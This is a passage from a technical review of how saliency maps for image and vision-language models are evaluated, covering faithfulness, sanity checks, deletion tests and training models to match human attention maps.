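An average over a dataset also needs a confidence interval. Poolpol and colleagues use the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation across inputs divided by the square root of the number of inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and 100 inputs, the interval is the mean plus or minus about 0.04. This interval accounts for the limited number of inputs but not for the choice of baseline or method. To account for that choice, the analyst can repeat the whole analysis with every baseline that seems reasonable and report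 the results side by side. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that published studies state such choices.

For the eight patterns, the most useful number is the share of inputs whose pattern changes between two runs:

pattern-change rate = inputs with a different pattern in the second run / all inputs

The cut-offs must stay the same in both runs. In the example with 1,000 photographs, an independent second run would give a rate of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Computing the rate separately for each pattern also helps, because the overall rate can be acceptable even when the list for one pattern is unreliable. Of the 140 photographs that the first run assigned to sufficient context, the second would assign only about 50 to that pattern again.

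Repetition is also a partial remedy. If the analyst makes five independent runs and keeps the majority pattern, the error rate in the example falls from 10% to about 0.9%. The list would then contain about 58 photographs, including nearly all of the 50 real cases. Real inputs would benefit unequally, because those close to a cut-off are assigned the wrong pattern more often than the rest. Five runs with the same unsuitable baseline would repeat the same error.

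A saliency map can score perfectly on all these checks without depending on the model. For example, a map that highlights the centre of every photograph would pass them.

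## When saliency maps do not reflect what the model used

A saliency map that always highlights the centre often looks plausible to people, but it would look the same whatever the model used, so nobody can rely on it to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

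An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that had no part in the prediction. The judge can't tell this from the explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. They conclude that faithfulness tests should not use human ratings or labels, which rules out overlap scores for that purpose.

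An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful. In another of their examples, an imaginary system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, but the highlights never show what the model used. Annotators rarely mark punctuation, so overlap scores would be higher on right answers, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model succeeds when it uses the same evidence as people.

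The horse classifiers from the first section show how faithfulness and human-like evidence can combine.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the horse | The map highlights the horse. Overlap is high, or low if the classifier needs only a small part of the horse. | The map may land on the horse anyway (high overlap) or on the background (low overlap). |
| Classifier uses the copyright tag | The map highlights the tag. Overlap is close to zero. | The map may land on the horse (high overlap) or on something else, such as a fence (low overlap). |

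An analyst who sees a high score can rule out only a faithful map of the classifier that uses the tag, and one who sees a low score can't rule out anything. The most harmful case is a high score for the classifier that uses the tag, because the analyst then has no reason to look further.

Saliency maps are rarely completely faithful or completely unfaithful to what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because every explanation simplifies the model, it must be wrong for some inputs, so it is too easy to show that a method is unfaithful by finding a counterexample. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

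### How a map can fit an object that the model ignores

A high score for a model that ignores the object could be a rare accident, but there is an argument that it could happen routinely:

1. Some saliency methods trace the outlines of objects whatever the model has learned.
2. Boxes and masks around objects contain those outlines.
3. With such a method, overlap can therefore be high even if the model ignores the object.

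The second premise is true, but a photograph also has edges outside the object. If a bird is flying across a clear sky, almost every edge belongs to the bird, so an edge map has an SC close to 1. If the bird is sitting in a thicket, most of the edges belong to twigs, and the SC is much lower. The argument therefore works best for photographs of a single prominent object, which are common in ImageNet.

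Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, supply the evidence for the first premise. They noticed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. They also worked out why an untrained network can act like one. Their example is a network that slides a single filter of 3 × 3 weights over the image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

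gradient at pixel (i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), for k and l from −1 to 1

Here w is the filter, and a is 1 where the ReLU passes a signal and 0 where it blocks one. In a uniform area, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some ReLUs pass a signal and others don't, so the gradient changes there.

For example, suppose a row of six pixels has brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. An untrained network takes the difference between each pixel and the one to its left, subtracts 0.1, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Only the step from 0 to 1 gives a nonzero value after the ReLU. The gradient of the output is therefore −1 at the last dark pixel, +1 at the first bright one and 0 everywhere else, so the saliency map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

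Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers. Researchers have to test whether it does for each saliency method.

### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

The parameter-randomisation test computes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. The main version randomises the last layer first and works back towards the input, which takes 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A map that stays the same throughout can't depend on anything the network learned.

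Guided Backpropagation failed the test on every network in the study. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives clean, sharp maps. These maps barely changed even when every weight was random. If a map stays on a bird as the weights are randomized, its SC stays the same too, so the score would not be evidence of what the model learned in training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

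The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were mixed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the researchers used absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. The weights therefore affected whether a pixel counted for or against the class more than how strongly it stood out. An analyst who takes absolute values before computing overlap discards the signs, which are the part of the map that responded to the weights.

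The choice of similarity measure also affects the results for the other methods. Under structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM therefore passed less clearly than the summary of the results suggests.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation's map of a handwritten 0 gave positive scores to most of the digit.

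*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the choice of task may have determined the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network still responds to the digit, so a faithful map of that network may highlight it, as a faithful map of the trained network would. The two maps then match even though the saliency method works properly. In causal terms, the task affects both the trained model and the images used in the test, so it can distort the measured effect of changing the model.

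Saliency maps can be tested on tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one such task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of five categories that included espresso. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both photographs for a random network.

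This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so it isn't simply an edge detector. But it doesn't make the method safe for comparing models with people. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights changed, while Guided Backpropagation maps did not, so the task can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons with human annotations mostly use such photographs. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye.

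Passing the randomization test proves little. A method that returned a new pattern of random dots every time would pass, and some of the change in plain gradients may be noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomizes the last layer first. This version leaves the early layers intact until late in the test, so a part of the image that produced strong signals in those layers still sends strong signals into the random layers above. A faithful map of the partly random network may therefore resemble the map of the original network.

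Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because maps of random dots would also differ before and after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that passing the test is too weak a condition to distinguish between most methods. The test is still useful for rejecting a method, provided the analyst runs it on the same kind of images used to compute the overlap scores.

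### Tests with a known answer

A more direct test of a saliency method is to build a model whose evidence is known and check whether the map shows it. Bang and colleagues tested a simple case with one small cue, a coloured square added to handwritten digits. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) aimed to cover models that combine several cues. A classifier might recognise a baseball bat from the bat itself, from a player and a glove together, or from the glove, but only when a player is present.

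The researchers imitated such cases with black images of 64 × 64 pixels that could contain a white letter (A or B), a box of 10 × 10 pixels and a box of 4 × 4 pixels, all in random positions. These features can combine in 12 ways. The researchers controlled what a network had to learn by choosing the label for each combination. In one setting, the label was 1 only if both boxes were present. In another, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter otherwise. To confirm that a network had learned the intended rule, they checked that it was almost perfectly accurate on new images of every combination.

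They tested ten saliency methods on seven such rules and counted an average IoU above 0.5 as correct. On the two rules that required only one object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though every method failed in some cases. Results got worse as the images contained more objects, even when the rule stayed the same. On the five rules that combined objects, no method reached 0.5. The maps for different rules often looked alike, so a user could not have used them to tell which rule the network followed.

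A high IoU is hard to reach on the small box, since shifting a map of it by two pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33. But if the two boxes count as one region of 116 pixels, a map that covers only the large box has an IoU of 0.86 even though it misses half of the rule. So the small box alone doesn't explain the failures. Larger networks gave similar results, and the worst cases were worse with natural backgrounds.

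Part of the difficulty is that a model can base its answer on something missing from the image. If an image contains only the large box, the network that looks for both boxes answers 0 because the small box is absent, and no pixel represents that absence. The benchmark therefore specifies no object that a map should highlight in such images. Box and mask annotations and saliency maps in general cannot mark an absence either.

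These tests compare the map with the known answer automatically. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can read the answer from the map. The researchers trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs that had a caption at the bottom. For one network, the caption always named the right category, and for others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. The researchers then removed the captions and measured accuracy again to estimate whether each network relied more on the picture or on the caption.

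They then showed 50 people Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of these networks and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With six judgements per person, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the maps may have helped, but not by much. People were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

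Some of these errors may have come from people misreading faithful maps. An overlap score would avoid that problem by measuring the saliency in the caption directly. But participants knew from the questions that the caption might matter, and analysts often have no such hint. Someone who doesn't suspect a cue has to notice it first, and may never do so if it has no clear location. For example, a slight blur over the whole background could predict the label, but a map would have no specific region to highlight.

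### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows a limit on what better methods could achieve. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, when the model could be any member of a broad class of functions, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, a map can be no better than a random guess for working out how the model's output would change if the input changed.

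Suppose two models each take a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so any method that satisfies it gives x a score of 1 in both models. Yet a slight increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, which running each model again at x = 1.01 would show.

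Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no saliency method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which lack completeness, and plain gradients would distinguish these two models immediately. The theorem also describes the worst case over a class of models, so a map may still be informative for the networks that training usually produces. And it concerns predictions about changed inputs. A score of 1 still correctly describes how much the output rose between the baseline and the input, which is enough for some purposes.

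Analysts usually compare saliency maps with human reasoning to predict how a model will behave when its input changes. For example, an analyst who finds that a horse classifier's map highlights the horse wants to conclude that the classifier will still work without the copyright tag. For these methods, that conclusion needs evidence beyond the map.

### Judging the method and the model with the same score

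Some researchers use overlap with human annotations to judge a model, assuming that the saliency method is faithful. Others use it to judge a saliency method, assuming that the model relies on the annotated object. The same score can't support both conclusions, because drawing either one requires assuming the other. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar point out that judging methods this way is unreliable when a model relies on spurious correlations, and finding such models is one of the main reasons for using saliency maps.

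A simple formula for the pointing game shows the problem. Let f be the share of maps that are faithful and m the share of photographs in which the model relies on the object. Let b be the probability that an unfaithful map peaks on the object anyway. If these are independent of each other,

hit rate = f × m + (1 − f) × b

Suppose the unfaithful maps trace outlines so well that b is 0.9. A hit rate of 80% is then compatible with very different situations.

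| Faithful maps | Photographs in which the model relies on the object | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |

The hit rate is one number that depends on at least two unknowns. More photographs would make it more precise but wouldn't separate the unknowns. Tests with a known answer do separate them, because the researchers set m when they build the model.

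*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) illustrates how the problem arises in practice. It proposes several new saliency methods and compares them with established ones on VGG16, an older convolutional network, using ImageNet photographs with exact object masks. For many of the methods, Zimmermann and Loho chose the layer and settings partly by how well the saliency maps overlapped with the masks on 50 photographs. They then tested the methods on 566 other photographs, which prevents the settings from fitting particular images, but they used the same network for both steps. If an analyst later used the chosen settings to check whether VGG16 relies on objects, the check would be biased towards finding that it does, because the settings were chosen partly for producing maps that highlight objects.

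Guided Backpropagation had one of the highest pointing-game scores among the established methods, at 0.887 compared with 0.458 for a random map. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the method's maps barely changed when they randomised a network's weights. Its high score might therefore reflect VGG16's use of objects, the method's tendency to trace outlines, or both.

### When low overlap reflects different evidence

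Low overlap can also be misread. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) presents a saliency method for models that answer questions about images in whole sentences. The method weights the model's attention by gradients and combines the results for all the words of the answer. Shen compared the method's maps for Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, with the VQA-HAT maps, which show the parts of blurred photographs that people sharpened.

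For one photograph, the question was what type of court was shown. People sharpened the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. For another, the question was whether the people in a boat were going forward or backward. The human map highlighted the boat, while the model's highlighted the oars and the splash, and the model was again correct. Both model maps overlapped poorly with the human maps, although a court's surface is arguably better evidence of its type than the player is. These are two selected examples, and nobody covered the court or the oars to check that the answers depended on them. But they show that a correct answer with low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the model used a shortcut.

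The average scores depended heavily on the saliency method. GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.250 with the human maps. An existing method that also combines attention and gradients scored −0.153 when it used all the layers of the same model and 0.171 when it used only the last 12. An earlier study, which used a different method and model, had reported −0.20 and concluded that such models look at very different regions from people. Shen disagrees, arguing that the models had been "viewed through the wrong lens".

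Shen is right that the −0.20 may reflect the method more than the models. But agreement with people can't show which saliency method is right, because a model that really uses different evidence from people should get a low score. Shen also reports the settings that gave the best results. Removing one component of GLIMPSE, the extra weight on later layers, lowered the correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. Choosing between these versions requires evidence other than the human maps, and Shen provides some by removing parts of the image.

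### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes the most salient parts of an input first and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the most salient parts first. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the deletion test and recover quickly in the insertion test. Researchers usually report the area under the confidence curve, so a lower area is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

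GLIMPSE did better than the other saliency methods on both tests. With up to 30% of the image patches removed or restored, its deletion score was 0.617 and its insertion score was 0.424. The human maps did better than GLIMPSE, with a lower deletion score of 0.589 and a higher insertion score of 0.502. On average, the parts that people sharpened affected the model's output at least as much as the parts that GLIMPSE identified. This suggests that photographs like the one of the tennis court are exceptions.

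However, the insertion test favours the human maps, because Shen restored patches to a blurred image, which is almost exactly what people did to produce the maps. Unsurprisingly, the parts they chose also help a capable model.

The result also shows that a map can score well on deletion and insertion tests without depending on the model. People made the human maps years before the model existed, and the maps would stay the same if someone randomised its weights, yet they get the best scores. The tests measure whether a particular map fits a particular model. They don't show whether the saliency method would have produced a different map for a different model, which an analyst looking for faults needs to know. A method that traces objects will do well on models that use objects and fail on models that don't, so researchers also need to run deletion tests on models with known faults.

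Zimmermann and Loho's results for VGG16 show how far overlap and deletion scores can diverge. Their deletion test, pixel-flipping, replaces the most salient pixels with the image's average value. They report the drop in the class score, so a higher number is better here.

| Method | Pointing game | Pixel flipping, first 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM (one of the new methods) | 0.938 | 1.590 |
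| Guided Backpropagation | 0.887 | 2.091 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.827 | 1.245 |
| LayerCAM | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.611 | 2.255 |
| Random map | 0.458 | 1.585 |

The version of SplitCAM with the best pointing-game score did no better than a random map at pixel flipping, and Grad-CAM++ did worse. (Several methods have results for more than one layer, and other versions of SplitCAM did better at pixel flipping.) Anyone choosing a method by overlap would have rejected LayerCAM, which was the best of these methods at pixel flipping.

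The random map may have scored well because removing random pixels scatters small grey specks over the whole photograph, which can confuse a network even if none of the pixels mattered much. Removing a connected region leaves the rest of the photograph intact, so pixel flipping may underrate methods like Grad-CAM++, whose smooth maps highlight connected regions.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much it matters what replaces a deleted patch. In their breast MRI study, they deleted patches by setting them to black, white, or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives deletion scores for two of these options, and lower is better.

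| Order of deletion | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods were close to random, and HiResCAM was nominally worse. The black value was outside the range of any test scan, so the patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they appeared. With attention masking, random deletion disrupted the classifier much less, and the differences between the methods became clear. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also swapped first place depending on the replacement, but their confidence intervals always overlapped, so this is little evidence that either is better. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the values may differ for a better one. But black patches should cause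 the same problem for any network that has never seen such values in training.

Attention masking works only for transformers. Another option is to retrain the network on images with the salient parts removed, so that its training data includes such gaps. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind in which several saliency methods did little better than random. But the retrained network isn't the one the map was meant to explain, and it may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

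A fair comparison between Grad-CAM and maps of attention weights also has to account for the fact that only Grad-CAM's maps change with the answer being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the possible answers, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random deletion. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention maps therefore came from its maps being specific to one answer.

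Even if patches could be removed perfectly, a deletion test could mislead when the model can use either of two regions. If a classifier can recognise a horse photograph from either the horse or the tag, deleting only the tag changes nothing, like removing one of the two insults in Carton and colleagues' example, and a map that highlights the tag looks unfaithful. An insertion test would detect the tag, because the tag alone is enough for the classifier to recognise the photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to the assumption behind such tests that each part of the input contributes independently. When deletion and insertion disagree, an analyst should delete the candidate regions separately and then together.

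Measures of explanation quality also need tests with a known answer. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by a known amount and checked whether six measures detected the damage. Infidelity, an established measure, failed to detect it when they shuffled an explanation's values. Complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, scored the damaged explanation as better than the intact one. The study used tabular data, so the results may not carry over to photographs. But the same check is easy to run on saliency maps by shuffling the patches of each map and confirming that the deletion score gets worse.

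### Comparing with a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance. The paper proposes using networks with random weights as a null hypothesis, the result to expect if there is nothing to find.

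Applied to overlap, this means computing the average score for the trained network and for many randomised copies, with the same images, saliency method and cut-off. The chance of a score at least as high as the trained network's, if training made no difference, is then roughly

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

If the trained network has an average SC of 0.62 and none of 19 randomised copies reaches that value, then p is 1/20, or 0.05. If the copies instead score between 0.58 and 0.66, the 0.62 is not evidence that training made the network rely on objects, even if it is well above the chance level for random pixels. The second outcome is more likely with Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet photographs.

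A trained network can also score lower than its randomised copies. If the saliency method tends to trace outlines but still responds somewhat to the weights, the map for a network that relies on a copyright tag may overlap less with the horse than the map for a random network. An analyst who checks only for unusually high scores would miss this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a randomised network "a low bar". A score above those of the random copies shows that the weights affect the map, but not that the map is faithful. The paper suggests other comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a copy from partway through training. Each tests a different explanation of the result. For example, if a copy from early in training has the same overlap but much lower accuracy, the overlap can't be what makes the final network accurate.

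When saliency maps are scored against human annotations, the most useful baseline may be a network known to ignore the object. An analyst could add a tag to every horse photograph in a copy of the training data, train a second network on that copy, and confirm that its answers follow the tag when the tag and the horse are in different pictures. If this network's maps overlap with the horse almost as much as those of the network under study, the saliency method can't distinguish the two cases and the original overlap score is uninformative. If the second network's overlap is close to zero, the method can at least detect a cue of that kind. A cue on the horse itself, such as the colour of its coat, would need a separate test.

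## Training models to match human maps

Some researchers train models to match human maps by penalizing differences between a model's saliency map and the human one. The model may lower this penalty by starting to rely on what people marked, or by changing its map while still relying on the same cue as before.

The copyright tag on the horse photographs shows how a saliency map can change while the model's reliance on a cue stays the same. Let t be the tag's visibility, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). Suppose a classifier's evidence for "horse" stays at 0 until t reaches 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at t = 0.75, and then stays there. Every photograph in the dataset has a t of 0 or 1, where the curve is flat, so a gradient map gives the tag no importance, even though removing the tag lowers the evidence from 1 to 0. A training penalty on the tag's gradient would already be zero, so it would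 not push this classifier to change. Integrated Gradients with a tagless baseline would still reveal the tag's influence, so whether the cue stays hidden depends on the saliency method.

### Penalising gradients outside the human set

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the gradient penalty. An expert marks the features that should not matter, and training minimises, in simplified form,

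loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (gradient at feature i)², summed over the features marked as irrelevant

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy. The penalty applies only outside the human set, so the model can use anything inside that set, including a spurious cue on the object.

Ross and colleagues report models that generalise much better on several datasets when training and test conditions differ. This evidence comes from test accuracy rather than the map, which matters because a classifier with the flat curve would have a perfect gradient map and still fail on photographs without the tag. Better accuracy after the cue disappears therefore suggests that the model itself has changed, though not necessarily because the annotations were right.

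### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues, whose survey of 84 networks found alignment falling among the most accurate ones, proposed a remedy that also uses the positive part of the human map. Their neural harmonizer trains a network to classify ImageNet photographs and to match the ClickMe maps:

loss = λ₁ × Σ ‖z(model map)⁺ − z(human map)⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ × Σ (weight)²

The first sum runs over several scales. At each one, the procedure blurs and shrinks both maps a little further, so they have to match in the general region as well as in details. The function z subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without this step, a network could lower the loss by making all its gradients larger or smaller. The plus sign indicates that only values above the mean count, which focuses the comparison on the areas that matter most to the network or to people. The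 last term is a common penalty on large weights.

The researchers trained four networks this way. They used all of ImageNet's training photographs but applied the first term only to those with a ClickMe map. The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and the model became 4% more accurate. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNet-B0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate.

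The 72.6% figure is weak evidence about what the ViT uses, because it comes from the same plain gradients that the training adjusted. The accuracy gain is more informative, but the training recipe may have contributed to it. For VGG16 and ResNet-50, the researchers confirmed that the same recipe without human maps only matched published accuracy. They don't mention such a check for the ViT, which benefited most.

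The experiment with partly hidden animals was a better test because it compares answers instead of maps. The harmonizer's loss does not reward matching people's answers on hidden objects, but the harmonised networks, especially the ViT, still broke the trend for more accurate networks to behave less like people. As more of the important parts became visible, an ordinary ViT was less efficient than people or the harmonised ViT at using them to answer correctly.

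This is good evidence that the harmonised ViT uses visual information differently. Clicktionary players had chosen the visible parts, so a network that has learned to rely on such parts should do well when it sees little else. But a network that merely copes better with scrambled backgrounds would improve too. Revealing the same number of pixels from parts that the players ignored would be one way to distinguish the two explanations. If the harmonised ViT gained just as much from those pixels, human-chosen features would not be the reason.

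### Whether the maps have to be right

Penalising a model's saliency map can improve the model even when the map it is trained to match is nonsense. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two methods that train a model to answer questions about photographs using the regions people consider relevant. HINT penalises a model when its gradients rank the regions of a picture differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises a model when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one, and when the region that most supports the right answer supports a wrong answer even more.

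Both methods had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset designed to penalize guessing. The most common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test data, so a model that ignores the picture and gives the most common training answer does badly. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with deliberately bad maps.

| Maps used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
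|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Based on human data | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed, so that irrelevant regions score highest | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, with new values on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The content of the maps made no measurable difference. Models trained on good maps and models trained on bad maps also matched on which questions they got right and wrong about 90% of the time. Even a model trained without maps, using a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the data, reached 48.9% accuracy.

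Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties work by making the model forget the usual answers. Forgetting them should hurt on VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same, and both methods lowered accuracy there, from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also argue that a model that used the picture would not lose so much accuracy on its training data. This argument is weaker, because a model that stops guessing from the question should lose whatever accuracy the guessing had provided. The results with random maps are enough to support the conclusion without it.

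The human maps had some effect on the models' gradients. HINT and SCR found relevant regions more often with human data than with the bad maps. But for 70% of HINT's right answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was still not among the three that the human data ranked highest. The models' maps became slightly more like the human ones and accuracy rose by eight or nine points, but the two changes were almost unrelated.

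This result also means that higher accuracy under changed conditions doesn't by itself show that human maps helped. An improvement like the one Ross and colleagues report could come from the penalty itself, and so could part of the harmonizer's gain. To credit the human maps, researchers have to train a second model on wrong maps and show that it does worse.

For text, the benefit of human maps isn't even consistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained the attention weights of four language models on words that people had highlighted, across 14 tasks. Average performance improved on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 model-task combinations, about what chance would produce if the training had no effect. With three runs per combination, a small benefit on particular tasks could easily go unnoticed. BERT's improvements were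 more consistent from run to run than those of the other models.

### Tuning a vision transformer on fixations

Knights included a control with wrong maps from the start. The model was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google, and the human data came from SALICON, which approximates eye fixations with mouse movements on 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs. Fine-tuning minimised

loss = distance from the original model's final representation + KL divergence between the attention map and the human map

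The attention map here comes from attention rollout. Training changed only the weights in the attention layers, about a third of the total. A control model was trained the same way, but with each photograph paired with the fixations from a different photograph.

The tuned model matched human fixations better than the original and the control on all five measures, so it had learned something about particular photographs as well as people's tendency to look at the centre. Knights also checked for three human tendencies that aren't explicit in the loss. The table shows differences in attention density for two of them, where positive values mean a preference for living things or for small objects.

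| | Living over non-living | Small over large objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.077 | +0.030 |
| Original model | +0.021 | −0.007 |
| Control with shuffled fixations | +0.025 | −0.0004 |
| Tuned model | +0.029 | +0.009 |

On the third, how concentrated attention is, the tuned model moved about a tenth of the way from the original to people.

Copying where people look could explain why the model's preference for large objects reversed, although Knights cites the reversal as evidence that the model did more than copy. The human maps favour small objects, and when two maps are blended, their density differences blend in the same proportions. Mixing about one-fifth of the human maps into the original model's maps would raise the difference from −0.007 to zero, and a larger share would make it positive. The shuffled fixations also produced half of the increase in the preference for living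 things, so that half doesn't depend on what people looked at in each picture.

Accuracy didn't measurably change on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted ones, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Knights presents this as alignment "at no cost". But the model's map may have become more human-looking without any change in the evidence the model uses. Training penalised any change in the model's final representation, and the layer that turns this representation into an answer was frozen. If the penalty had worked perfectly on every possible image, the tuned model would give exactly the same answers as the original, including on photographs with the object or the background covered, so it would be using the same evidence as before.

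Equal accuracy is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because two models can be equally accurate and still get different photographs right. A direct test would be to cover parts of the photographs and count how often the two models' answers differ. Without that test, the study shows that fixations can change a transformer's attention map, but gives little reason to think that the classifier recognises objects differently.

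The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM as the map, the correlation with human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that training can redirect a transformer's attention without damaging what the model has learned, because its attention weights are separate from its other weights, whereas a convolutional network has no such separation. This may be right, but the two experiments also differed in the type of map, the learning rate and the weight of the human data. If so, it is also a reason for caution about attention maps, because the part of the model that produces them can change while the answers stay the same.

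### Rewarding overlap during reinforcement learning

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied the idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning, each model practised on 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The reward was

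reward = 1 if the answer is right + 1 if the format is right + share of the saliency inside the box

The last term is the energy-based pointing game from the section on overlap measures. For each question, the model writes eight responses, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. This favours whole responses whose maps happen to fall inside the box, whereas the harmonizer adjusts the map directly.

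The saliency map had to take little compute because training needs one for every response. It measures how much each image patch contributes directly, through attention, to the scores of the words the model writes. It includes only the contributions that pass through the written reasoning to the answer. The table gives the overlap on test questions for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Share of saliency inside the box | Pointing game |
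|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| After fine-tuning on written reasoning | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the saliency reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The pointing game score rose by 14 percentage points in total, but only about six of those came from the saliency reward. Accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, rose from 84.0% to 88.2%, but fine-tuning alone had already raised it to 87.2%. Across nine benchmarks, adding the saliency reward improved the average by 1.5%. Some scores fell, including MMBench, which dropped from 82.8% to 81.8% over the whole procedure.

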